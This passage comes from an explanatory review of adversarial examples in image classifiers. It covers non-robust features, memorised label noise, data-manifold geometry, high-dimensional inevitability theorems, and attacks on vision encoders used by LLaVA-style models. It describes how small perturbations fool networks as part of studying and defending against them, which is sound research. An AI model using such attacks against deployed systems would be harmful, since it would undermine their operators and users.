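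ΔCLIP is larger than the other models and was trained against stronger attacks in its last stage, so data doesn't explain the whole difference. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, made a fairer comparison using image encoders of the same size. They connected each encoder to LLaVA, an open model that describes pictures and answers questions about them. The caption scores below measure how well the model's descriptions match those written by people, and can exceed 100. The attack had a budget of 8/255.

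| Image encoder | Caption score, unaltered pictures | Caption score, strong attack | Question accuracy, strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 0% |
| FARE, adversarial training on ImageNet | 87.6 | 13.0 | 14.2% |
| Adversarial training on web data | 96.1 | 41.6 | 25.9% |

The encoder with web-scale adversarial training was the most robust and also lost less quality than FARE on unaltered pictures. FARE also has to keep its features close to CLIP's, which Malik and colleagues think limits its robustness. But when they gave a larger web-trained encoder further adversarial training on ImageNet, its caption score under attack fell from about 44 to 33. So further adversarial training on a narrower dataset can undo some of the benefit of a varied one.

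Changing the objective late in training can also fail. When Malik and colleagues adversarially trained LLaVA with an ordinary CLIP encoder, its caption score on unaltered pictures fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and its score under attack was zero. They usually leave the encoder unchanged at this stage, so the language model probably had to learn from features that the attacker could still corrupt. With a robust encoder, the same training raised the score under attack from 41.6 to 43.5. Wang and colleagues saw a similar failure with ordinary CLIP.

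The text paired with the images may also matter. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) adversarially trained CLIP on ImageNet using detailed captions instead of class names. The aim was to make CLIP more robust on datasets it had not seen.

### Memorised label errors

Datasets can also contain wrong labels, and a network that fits every training example has to learn them. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) reports such errors in MNIST and CIFAR-10. A network can memorise a wrong label without losing standard accuracy if it gives the wrong answer only in a tiny region around that example. But an attacker can move nearby inputs into that region.

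Sanyal and colleagues proved that a few wrong labels can be enough to make almost every input vulnerable. In a simple case of their theorem, the data fall evenly into k groups. Each group contains a single class and is small enough for an attacker to move any member onto any other. If each label is wrong with probability η, then with

m ≥ (k/η) ln(k/δ)

training examples, every group contains at least one wrong label with probability 1 − δ. With 1,000 groups and 1% of labels wrong, about 1.15 million examples are enough for 99% certainty. Any classifier that fits all of these labels is then vulnerable on every input, whatever its architecture.

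One experiment used 4,000 noisy copies of one handwritten 0 and one handwritten 1, with some of the labels reversed. Across a range of mislabelling rates, a network trained until it fitted every label still made almost no mistakes on unaltered test images, but its error under attack rose sharply. In the network's internal features, most adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training images of the other class, as the theory predicts. On the full MNIST dataset, wrong labels also raised the error under attack much faster than the ordinary test error.

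Adversarial training prevents some of this memorisation. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of MNIST, and an ordinarily trained network fitted all of them. An adversarially trained network misclassified 997 training images, of which 994 had random labels, but it still fitted most of the roughly 9,000 random labels.

The same tendency may explain part of the drop in standard accuracy. A network can fail to distinguish a correctly labelled picture of an unusual cat from a mislabelled picture, because few other training images resemble that cat. Sanyal and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks often failed to fit such unusual pictures and then misclassified similar ones in the test set.

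Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, extended the theorem to any data confined to a bounded region, without assuming single-class groups. However, their general bound requires more than 10⁷⁸⁴ images for MNIST with a budget of 0.2, whereas experiments show the effect with 50,000. They also proved that no theorem covering all data and all classifiers could require far fewer examples, since for some data a classifier can memorise exponentially many noisy examples and remain robust. The harm seen in practice must therefore depend on the real data or on how networks memorise, which again involves implicit bias.

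*The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) proves that when a model fits noisy data without losing accuracy, its error under attack can become extremely large, even if the true relationship between inputs and labels is robust.

Human labelling mistakes seem to reduce adversarial robustness less than random ones. Paleka and Sanyal trained networks on CIFAR-10 labels from human annotators, about 9% of which were wrong. These networks were almost as robust as those trained on the original labels, while networks trained with the same rate of random errors were clearly less robust. People tend to mislabel unusual pictures, and few other pictures are similar enough to these for an attacker to exploit the mistake.

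Label noise is therefore probably not the main cause of adversarial examples in photographs. If human errors in 9% of the labels hardly change a network's robustness, correcting the much rarer errors in the original CIFAR-10 is unlikely to help much. Sanyal and colleagues had already concluded that removing wrong labels would not be enough, and pointed to the features that networks learn as a second cause. They also found, as the later work on feature averaging did, that finer labels improved robustness.

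### The same pictures in a different form

How a dataset represents its images can affect robustness even when their content and labels stay the same. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) give a simple example in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*. Suppose an image has 3,072 values, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In one task, the label depends on whether the first value exceeds 0.5, and in another, on whether the average of all the values does.

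A one-to-one mapping can turn the first task into the second, so a perfect classifier exists for both. With a budget of 8/255, an attacker can change the answer on about 6% of inputs in the first task. In the second, the sum of the values typically lies within about 16 of the threshold, but the attacker can shift it by 96, so almost every input is vulnerable.

Ding and colleagues also found a large difference in real data. They rounded every MNIST pixel to black or white, which hardly changes how the digits look, and used a training method that proves an upper limit on error under attack. The limit was 3.00% for the rounded digits and 37.70% for the originals. Both versions have the same number of pixels, so input dimension alone can't explain the gap. Rounding probably helps for the same reason as the thresholds that Schmidt and colleagues built into their MNIST network.

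They also made gradual changes, blurring the edges of MNIST digits to add greys and pushing CIFAR-10 colours towards their extremes. They trained and tested new networks on each version. Standard training reached similar accuracy on all of them, but robust accuracy after adversarial training varied widely. Even a brightness correction to CIFAR-10 changed robust accuracy, so photographs taken in different lighting might not be equally easy to defend.

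Part of the effect could come from keeping the perturbation budget fixed while the images change. One of the CIFAR-10 adjustments moves pixel values of 0.4 and 0.6 to about 0.28 and 0.72, more than doubling the distance between them, so a change of 8/255 is smaller relative to that distance. Ding and colleagues examined the distance between classes and the space available to the attacker, but found no definitive explanation in either.

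Xiong and colleagues found that most papers on data and robustness study one property of a dataset at a time, although few properties can change without affecting others. For example, reducing the number of input values also leaves fewer differences that distinguish the classes.

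## Whether vulnerability is a failure to generalise

A network can generalise well and still be fragile. A model generalises well when it does about as well on new examples as on its training examples. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) defines the generalisation gap as the difference between the average loss over the whole data distribution and the average loss on the training set. By this measure ordinary image networks do well, since they classify about 95% of new CIFAR-10 images correctly. Yet they are fragile even on the images they were trained on. Szegedy and colleagues fooled one network on every digit in its training set.

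*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that networks are fragile because they generalise well. On their view, photographs contain faint patterns that predict the label, networks learn to use them, and an attacker can reverse them with a small change. If so, reducing overfitting will not eliminate adversarial examples.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

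Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

E[ y·f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst change within the budget:

E[ min y·f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ for some γ > 0, where the minimum is over all changes δ of size at most ε.

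A useful feature is non-robust if an attacker can make this second average negative.

The artificial task from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* contains both kinds of feature. The strong feature matches the label 95% of the time, which gives it a correlation of 0.90 with the label. An attacker with a budget of 0.06 lowers this only to 0.84. The rescaled average of the 10,000 weak features has a correlation of about 0.95, which the same attacker changes to −0.95. Standard training rewards correlation with the label, so its loss does not favour the strong feature.

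Ilyas and colleagues also analysed two Gaussian classes with opposite means. Suppose an input has two values. The first averages +1 or −1, depending on the class, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages only +0.1 or −0.1, but its standard deviation is 0.05. The most accurate classifier on unaltered data weights each value by its mean divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 40. It is right 98.7% of the time. An attacker who can change the input by an ℓ2 distance of up to 0.2 can shift the score by 8, while the average score is +5 or −5, so robust accuracy is about 9%. More training examples would only bring a trained classifier closer to this one.

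For a close approximation of this problem, they proved that adversarial training learns the true means but inflates each variance s to

s/2 + 1/λ + √(s/λ + s²/4),

where λ falls as the attacker's budget grows. With λ = 10, the variances of 1 and 0.0025 become about 1.19 and 0.12. The two weights are then almost equal. Robust accuracy under the same attack rises to about 79%, and standard accuracy falls to about 86%, another case of the trade-off described earlier.

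*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (Li and Li, 2024) proved a similar result for a two-layer convolutional network. In their data, robust features are sparse and non-robust ones are dense. Standard training mainly learns the non-robust features, while adversarial training strengthens the robust features and suppresses the non-robust ones.

### Training on robust features alone

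To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues tried to filter the non-robust ones out of CIFAR-10:

1. They adversarially trained a network with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.
2. For each training image, they took another training image at random and adjusted its pixels until the network's penultimate layer responded to it almost as it did to the first image.
3. They gave the result the first image's label.
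4. They trained a new network on these images in the standard way and tested it on ordinary photographs.

Any pattern that the robust network does not use should come from the random starting image, so it should not predict the label. The control was the same procedure with an ordinarily trained network in the first step.

| Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
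|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Standard, images filtered by the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard, images filtered by the ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0% |

The third network never trained on an attacked image, yet it gained substantial robustness. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), a reply to critics, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues argued that this result counts against attributing vulnerability entirely to batch normalisation, stochastic gradient descent or a type of network, because the network was fairly robust even though all of these were present.

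Later tests were less favourable. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on similar filtered datasets and attacked them with AutoAttack. Robust accuracy was at most about 19% under an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) found that a network trained on filtered images kept 42.2% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 3/255, compared with 3.7% for an ordinary network. At the usual budget of 8/255, it kept only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network.

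Crawford and colleagues think that standard training found non-robust features in the filtered images. When they repeated the filtering with the new network, the resulting images looked like their random starting images rather than the intended class, as they do with an ordinary network. A robust feature may be made up of many non-robust ones, in which case filtering can't separate them. The first step of the experiment also uses adversarial training, so even the robustness it did produce comes partly from the worst-case objective.

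### Learning from apparently wrong labels

In their other, more surprising experiment, Ilyas and colleagues took each CIFAR-10 training image, chose a target class, and changed the image by at most 0.5 in ℓ2 so that an ordinary network would assign it to that class. They then labelled it with the target class. To a person, the result looks like an unaltered photograph with a wrong label. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

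In one version of the experiment, the researchers chose the target class at random. In the other, they always used the next class in the list, so every cat was labelled "deer". If a network trained on the second version learned from what people can see, it would call cats deer and get almost every test image wrong. The researchers also ran both versions on a simplified ImageNet with nine broad classes.

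| Training images | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards the next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The network trained on the next-class images gave the true class for 43.7% of CIFAR-10 test photographs and the shifted class for only 16.2%, where guessing would give 10% for each. The faint perturbations in its training images therefore influenced it more than the visible objects did. When Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with a robust network, the trained network gave the true class for 5.8% of test photographs and the shifted class for 65.5%.

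This is good evidence against overfitting as a full explanation. If the perturbations exploited accidents of one network's training, a second network that learned from them would be no more accurate on new photographs. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) also concludes that the features behind this sensitivity aren't just noise in a particular training set.

Useful non-robust features would also explain why attacks transfer between networks, since networks trained separately on the same kind of data would learn many of the same features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the next-class images. The better an architecture learned from these images, the more often attacks made for the original network fooled ordinary networks of that architecture.

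In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) found a flaw in the random-class version of the experiment. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Assigning labels at random removes the feature's correlation with the label, but an attack towards "cat" can increase the feature slightly, and a network can learn from the small correlation this creates. Goh trained a classifier on the random-class images using only ten robust linear features, and it classified 23.5% of ordinary test images correctly. The same method scored 6.81% with the next-class images, below chance. The visible features in those images strongly indicate the wrong class, and the attack's small changes can't reverse this, so the next-class result still holds.

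The formal definition of a useful non-robust feature is also too loose, because it includes a robust, useful feature mixed with a useless, fragile one, as Goh (2019) pointed out in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*. An attacker who perturbed such a mixture would be reversing the useless part. Engstrom and colleagues accepted this, but replied that a network trained on such perturbations would attach the useful part to the wrong class and fail on ordinary photographs, which the networks in their experiment did not do.

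### Adversarial examples with nothing to teach

Non-robust features do not account for every adversarial example. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, attacked one network while keeping ten others, trained from different random starting weights, on the correct answer. Each step of the attack lowered

L(f, x, target class) + average of L(fᵢ, x, true class),

where f is the network under attack and the fᵢ are the other ten. With a budget of 8/255, this fooled f 98.6% of the time, almost as often as an ordinary attack. But a freshly trained network gave the target class for only 0.8% of these images, compared with 52.1% for ordinary attacks.

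Nakkiran then repeated the next-class experiment with both kinds of attack:

| Attack used to make the training images | Test images given the true class | Test images given the shifted class |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Designed not to transfer | 2.5% | 75.9% |

The new network learned nothing useful from the non-transferring perturbations, and instead learned to match the visible animals to their wrong labels. Even with ordinary attacks, the visible features had more influence than the perturbations, the reverse of what Ilyas and colleagues found. Nakkiran used a smaller network and a different norm from theirs, and with ℓ2 attacks the true class was slightly ahead, at 33.2% to 27.3%. How far training favours non-robust features therefore seems to depend on the set-up.

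Fragility can arise even when the data have no fragile patterns to learn. Nakkiran generated images that were almost entirely black or white, with pixel values near −1 or +1 and a little noise, and gave 10% of them the wrong label. A linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 on this task. After a ResNet-18 had fitted 10,000 such images almost perfectly, a change of 0.01 was enough to alter its classification of nearly every test image. Stopping training after one pass through the data gave a robust network, so the vulnerability came from memorising the wrong labels, as in the experiments by Sanyal and colleagues.

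Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never denied that such "bugs" exist. They claimed that fixing all of them would still leave the non-robust features. They also took the fact that Nakkiran's attacks do not transfer as support for their explanation of why other attacks do.

Crawford and colleagues measured how common each kind is. They trained four more copies of a network from different random starting weights and compared the copies' average output before and after a successful attack on the original. They counted the attack as a bug if this average hardly changed. The cut-off in the table is one tenth of the typical difference between natural images of the two classes.

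| Budget | Bugs, standard training | Bugs, sharpness-aware training | Bugs, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |

The table shows what a standard attack produces when it can use the whole 8/255 budget, so the 0.2% does not show that bugs are rare within 8/255. Every change that fools a network at 1/255 is still available at 8/255, and Nakkiran found non-transferring attacks on nearly every image at that budget. Removing an ordinary network's non-robust features would probably leave it vulnerable.

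Sharpness-aware training looks for weights at which the loss stays low when the weights change slightly. It raised accuracy under perturbations of 1/255 from 66.5% to 79.1%, but accuracy at 8/255 stayed near zero. Crawford and colleagues also estimated how large a change to an image must be to alter the features a network relies on. The average was about 3 of the 255 brightness steps with either standard or sharpness-aware training, and about 13 with adversarial training. So sharpness-aware training removed bugs but left the fragile features as they were. Fragility may also have other sources, such as the interference between features that *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* proposes.

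### Whether other objectives find the same features

Li and colleagues asked whether non-robust features are useful for anything besides predicting labels. They extracted these features from a supervised network, as Ilyas and colleagues had done, and used the resulting images to train networks without labels by three methods. The first, contrastive learning, teaches a network to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same picture. The second has the network fill in hidden patches, and the third trains a diffusion model. Li and colleagues then fitted a linear classifier to what each network had learned and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with the original photographs.

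On CIFAR-10, the worst score across these methods and supervised training was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. With supervised training alone, the results of Ilyas and colleagues give nearly equal scores of 0.854 and 0.823. Similarly, attacks transferred well between supervised networks with different architectures, but poorly between networks with the same architecture and different training methods.

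Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training rather than "real" features. That goes beyond the evidence, because Ilyas and colleagues claimed only that these patterns predict labels. Contrastive learning rewards patterns that survive cropping and recolouring, so a network trained this way may well not learn a faint pattern that predicts the label. The experiment does show that the objective affects which patterns in an image a network learns.

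None of the alternatives solved the problem, though. The networks that learned without labels had little robustness under AutoAttack, even after training on the filtered "robust" images.

### Errors on and off the data manifold

Another way to test the link with generalisation is to separate attacks that produce natural-looking inputs from attacks that don't. Natural images are thought to lie near a data manifold, a set with far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible images. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) built a dataset whose manifold they knew exactly. It contains the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, each randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated.

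They first attacked the pixels in the usual way, with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, and then looked for the closest point on the manifold to each attacked image. That point was almost always the original image, so the attacks had left the manifold at nearly a right angle. They found the same result on handwritten characters, where they could only approximate the manifold.

Next they attacked along the manifold by changing a letter's shift, shear, scale and rotation. For real datasets, they trained a generative model for each class and changed the model's internal variables. These attacks made recognisable changes, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8. An altered image counted as adversarial only if its original label was still the most probable one.

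Stutz and colleagues then varied the number of training images from 250 to 40,000. As test error fell, attacks along the manifold succeeded less often. These attacks produce images that could occur naturally, so mistakes on them are ordinary generalisation errors. The success rate of the usual pixel attacks hardly changed, except in adversarially trained networks, which became more robust as test error fell. A success rate close to 100% could hide a small improvement, but on photographs of faces, measuring the average size of the perturbation led to the same conclusion. The result agrees with Carmon and colleagues' finding that extra photographs alone did not make an ordinarily trained network robust.

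The tilted boundary in the section on cross-entropy shows how an off-manifold error can arise when the training points never vary in the coordinate that the attacker mainly changes. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) proves a related result for two-layer ReLU networks. Adding dimensions that the data don't use leaves accuracy on natural inputs unchanged but makes a network trained on unaltered data easier to attack in those directions.

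This seems to contradict Ilyas and colleagues. If natural images never vary in a direction, that direction can't predict their labels, and a network couldn't learn anything useful from perturbations along it. Nakkiran suggests that an ordinary attack combines a useful component along the manifold with a random component that points off it.

Another possibility is that the manifold has some thickness. In the Gaussian example above, the second value varies so little that the data lie almost on a line, yet this value predicts the class better than the first. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) moves towards this view by defining on- and off-manifold directions according to how much the data vary along them, rather than whether they are useful. Under that definition, a feature can be both nearly off-manifold and predictive.

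### What is left of "generalisation"

Test accuracy measures performance only on natural inputs. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that natural images of one CIFAR-10 class vary in about 20 dimensions, while the inputs that an ordinary network confidently assigns to that class span about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions. A network can therefore generalise almost perfectly to new photographs and perform badly on nearly all other inputs. One could call this a failure to generalise to a different distribution, as some researchers do when they link adversarial examples to errors on noisy images. But this kind of failure does not imply overfitting, and more photographs of the usual kind would not obviously fix it.

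The usual meaning of "failure to generalise" fits adversarially trained networks much better. On CIFAR-10 they are far more robust on their training images than on new ones, which is a generalisation gap in the worst-case loss. Ilyas and colleagues suggest that closing this gap takes so much data because robust training discards the non-robust features, leaving less usable information in each image. In experiments by Stutz and colleagues, adversarial training needed 1.5 to 2 times as many images to match the standard accuracy of ordinary training.

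This weakens the claim that ordinary networks are fragile because they were trained on too few images. If a faint pattern predicts the label, it will still do so in a larger sample. A shortage of data matters mainly when the network is trained for robustness.

The feature view strengthens the claim that the training objective causes adversarial examples, because non-robust features in the data do harm only when training rewards a network for using them. In the experiments by Crawford and colleagues, changing the objective and keeping the images raised robust accuracy at 8/255 from 0.7% to 61.6%, while changing the images and keeping the standard objective raised it to 2.0%. Accurate classification on CIFAR-10 mostly doesn't depend on non-robust features. If it did, the feature view would count against the training account. The best network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained came within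 two percentage points of the ordinary network in the first experiment by Ilyas and colleagues on unaltered images, and it still classified most test images correctly under attack.

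## Arguments that high dimension makes adversarial examples unavoidable

Better training has made networks more robust, but the geometric account implies a limit on robustness that no training could exceed. Researchers have given several arguments for such a limit, based on different assumptions about the classifier and the data.

### Linear behaviour in many inputs

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are fragile because they behave too much like linear classifiers, whereas researchers before 2014 had suspected too much nonlinearity or overfitting. In a linear classifier with n inputs and weights of average size m, an ℓ∞ attack that changes each input by at most ε can shift the score by εmn, which grows with n. Designers choose units such as the ReLU partly because near-linear units are easy to train, so the same arithmetic should roughly apply to deep networks.

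The fast gradient sign method relies on this approximation. With changes of up to 0.25 per pixel, the method raised a shallow linear classifier's error on MNIST to 99.9%. An ensemble of twelve deep networks, trained from different starting weights, got 91.1% of attacked digits wrong. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved a digit steadily further in the attack's direction, the class scores changed along nearly straight lines and the wrong answer persisted over a wide range of distances. This is evidence against the earlier view that adversarial examples lie in tiny, scattered pockets.

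Linearity could also explain why attacks transfer. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a deep network and tested two simpler models on the altered images. When the deep network and a shallow linear classifier were both wrong, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. For an RBF network, which is confident only near certain centre points, the figure was 54.3%. The RBF network got 55.4% of attacked digits wrong, but its average confidence in these mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered digits. Deeper networks built to resist attacks in a similar way could not fit their training data well.

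The change an attack can make to the score, εmn, grows with n, but the score itself can grow with n too. Suppose each input value contributes an average of sm to the score of the correct class. The typical score is then smn, and an attack reverses it when ε exceeds s, regardless of n. Extra inputs make attacks easier when they carry little evidence about the class but still have large weights, and training sets the weights. Adversarial training also made the same near-linear networks much more robust. Near-linearity therefore helps explain how attacks on ordinary networks work, but it doesn't show that they must succeed.

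### How a rare error can be close to most points

A more general argument assumes only that the classifier sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose an input has 3,072 values, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a classifier errs on 1% of inputs. One way to keep the errors far from other points is to put them all on one side, so that the classifier errs exactly when the first value exceeds 2.33. Half of all points have a first value above 0, so they are within a distance of 2.33 of an error.

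The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a classical theorem, shows that at least half of all points lie within 2.33 of the error region, whatever its shape. A typical point is √3,072, or about 55, from the centre, so a move of about 4% of that length can produce an error. For an error rate of μ, the bound of 2.33 becomes Φ⁻¹(1 − μ), the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability μ.

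| Error rate | At least half of points have an error within | As a share of the typical distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.33 | 4.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.09 | 5.6% |
| 1 in a million | 4.75 | 8.6% |
| 1 in a billion | 6.00 | 10.8% |

Cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a million only doubles the distance. The distances in the middle column don't depend on the dimension. They look small in 3,072 dimensions because the points are so far from the centre and from one another. If the input were a single number, a move of 2.33 would be larger than most of the input values.

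Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, found the same effect in trained networks. Their two classes were concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. A ReLU network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones. But an attack that moved points along their own sphere, which kept their true class the same, found errors at an average distance of 0.18. For comparison, the two closest of 10,000 random points on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart. In fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors.

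Gilmer and colleagues proved that if a model errs on a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n in n dimensions. In 500 dimensions, this is 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.23 for an error rate of one in ten million. The proof assumes the data are spread evenly over the sphere. They also trained 60 networks of three designs, and wherever they could measure the error rate, the distances were close to this limit. So on this dataset, networks can become much more robust only by making far fewer errors.

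However, the limit does not apply to a model with no errors, and such a model exists for this task. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a network whose units square their inputs, which makes its boundary an ellipsoid. With unlimited data, it learned a perfect boundary and had no adversarial examples. With a million training points, most of the ellipsoid's 500 axes had the wrong length, although the estimated error rate was no more than one in 100 billion. When they started the network at a perfect solution and continued ordinary training, the average loss fell but the worst-case loss rose, and adversarial examples appeared after 1,000 steps. The data and the objective therefore determined whether the network had any errors, and the geometry put those errors close to most points.

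### Theorems that cover perfect classifiers

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, removed the need for errors by counting any change in the classifier's answer. Their main theorem concerns images whose n values lie between 0 and 1, so that every image is a point in an n-dimensional cube. It makes three assumptions:

- The classifier gives every point in the cube a label.
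- The class in question takes up at most half of the cube's volume.
- The images of that class are not too crowded together. Their density never exceeds U, where U = 1 would mean that they fill the cube evenly.

A random image from the class is then either misclassified or within an ℓ2 distance ε of a different answer, with probability at least

1 − U e^(−πε²) / (2πε).

This version uses an exponent corrected by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues. If U = 1, at least 85% of images are vulnerable at the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5, and 99% at a budget of 1.

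For real images, U may be enormous. If the images of a class use only half the range of each of 3,072 values, U is at least 2 to the power of 3,072, and the theorem guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 26. Two random points in the cube are typically less than 23 apart, so a change of 26 could turn one picture into a completely different one.

The theorem is also weak for ℓ∞ attacks. Even with U = 1, it guarantees nothing at a budget of 8/255. A much stronger guarantee would be false, because in Ding and colleagues' example, where the label depends on a single input value, such an attack succeeds on only about 6% of inputs.

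Shafahi and colleagues tested the role of dimension by enlarging MNIST digits, replacing each pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels. They proved that enlargement multiplies by b the ℓ2 change needed to fool every possible classifier. The length of the image also grows by b, so resisting attacks becomes no harder in principle. Ordinarily trained networks still became much easier to fool on larger digits. Adversarially trained networks matched the theory, tolerating about twice as large a change each time the image's width doubled. Shafahi and colleagues attributed the ordinary networks' extra fragility to weak training.

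But training did not fully explain how vulnerable a network was. With or without adversarial training, networks for CIFAR-10 were far more vulnerable than networks for enlarged digits with almost the same number of input values. Shafahi and colleagues suggest that photographs are harder because the images within each class are more varied, which makes U smaller.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, replaced the evenly filled cube with a more realistic model of images. They assume that a generator turns d random Gaussian numbers into an image and does so smoothly, so that changing those numbers by a distance t changes the image by at most Lt. If no class makes up more than half of the images, then for any classifier, the share of images with a different answer within a distance η is at least

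1 − √(π/2) e^(−η²/(2L²)).

At η = 2L, this share is 83%. If L = 1 and the images have a typical length of √d, a change of 2L is 20% of that length when d = 100, but only 2% when d = 10,000. The theorem therefore implies vulnerability to small changes only if images have many independent sources of variation and the generator is smooth.

Fawzi and colleagues estimated the limit on robustness for CIFAR-10 using a trained image generator that takes 100 random numbers as input. The limit implied that for a quarter of images, a change of at most 10% of the typical image length can alter any classifier's answer. The corresponding change was about 0.02% for an ordinary WideResNet, or 500 times smaller, and about 0.2% for an adversarially trained one, or 50 times smaller. The limit therefore explains very little of these networks' vulnerability.

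### Errors in random noise

The Gaussian calculation also applies to copies of a real photograph with Gaussian noise added. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) made many noisy copies of an image and counted how often a network misclassified them. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 per value and the network misclassifies 1% of the copies. For a CIFAR-10 image, the noise moves a typical copy about 5.54 away from the original. By the isoperimetric inequality, at least half of the copies are within 0.23 of a misclassified image. This bound holds for any classifier and requires no assumptions about how photographs are distributed.

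The inequality does not cover the original photograph, which has no noise, but for a linear classifier the original is also 0.23 from the nearest error. Ford and colleagues tested whether this relationship roughly holds for networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network made errors 1% of the time, then used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to the error they found was close to the linear prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated most, and its errors were further away than predicted.

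The prediction can be far off for a single image. For example, an ImageNet network labeled 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". The linear prediction put the nearest poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. But an attack that could aim for any wrong class found an error at only 0.024, which the network labeled "indri", a kind of lemur.

Ford and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples don't require strangely shaped decision boundaries, because ordinary errors in noise are enough to predict them. By the same relation, a linear classifier that withstands any ℓ2 change of 0.5 to an input can misclassify that input on no more than about one in 3.5 million random draws of noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.

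This is good evidence that the two kinds of error are linked, but it doesn't explain why networks make errors in noise. People classify noisy images better than networks do, so the images often still contain enough information to classify them. Both adversarial training and training on noisy images raised the noise level that networks could tolerate and moved the nearest errors further away. Geometry determines how far away the nearest errors are for a given error rate in noise, but that error rate depends heavily on training.

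### Networks with random weights

Untrained networks are also vulnerable, so a network can be vulnerable without a flawed training procedure. In a linear classifier with random weights, this happens because the weight vector is almost perpendicular to any given high-dimensional input x, which puts x close to the decision boundary. The distance is typically of order ‖x‖/√d, where d is the number of dimensions and ‖x‖ is the length of the input vector. For an input with 3,072 values, that is about 2% of ‖x‖.

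From 2020, theorists proved similar results for fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from the whole previous layer. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) extended these results to convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image. The perturbations in its proof were larger than necessary, and Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, reduced their size to order ‖x‖/√d, which is essentially the smallest possible. They also proved that a single gradient step finds such a perturbation with probability at least 95%.

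Their proof shows that, with high probability, the network's output on x is no larger than a fixed constant, its gradient there is not too small, and the gradient stays nearly the same over the distance the attack needs. A step of fixed length along the gradient therefore pushes the output past zero and reverses the answer. The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers that don't widen much from one to the next. It also requires smooth units, which excludes the ReLU, though Daniely and Mehalel expect the result to hold for ReLU networks too.

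Defenders of the training account can reply that the proofs don't cover trained networks, whose weights are not random. An untrained network's answer is unrelated to what a picture shows, so an attack has no accurate classification to spoil. Training changes the weights so that images of different classes get very different scores. Still, the theorems show that training starts from a fragile network, and training can also produce fragile geometry, such as tilted boundaries and oversized class regions.

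### The same pictures at higher resolution

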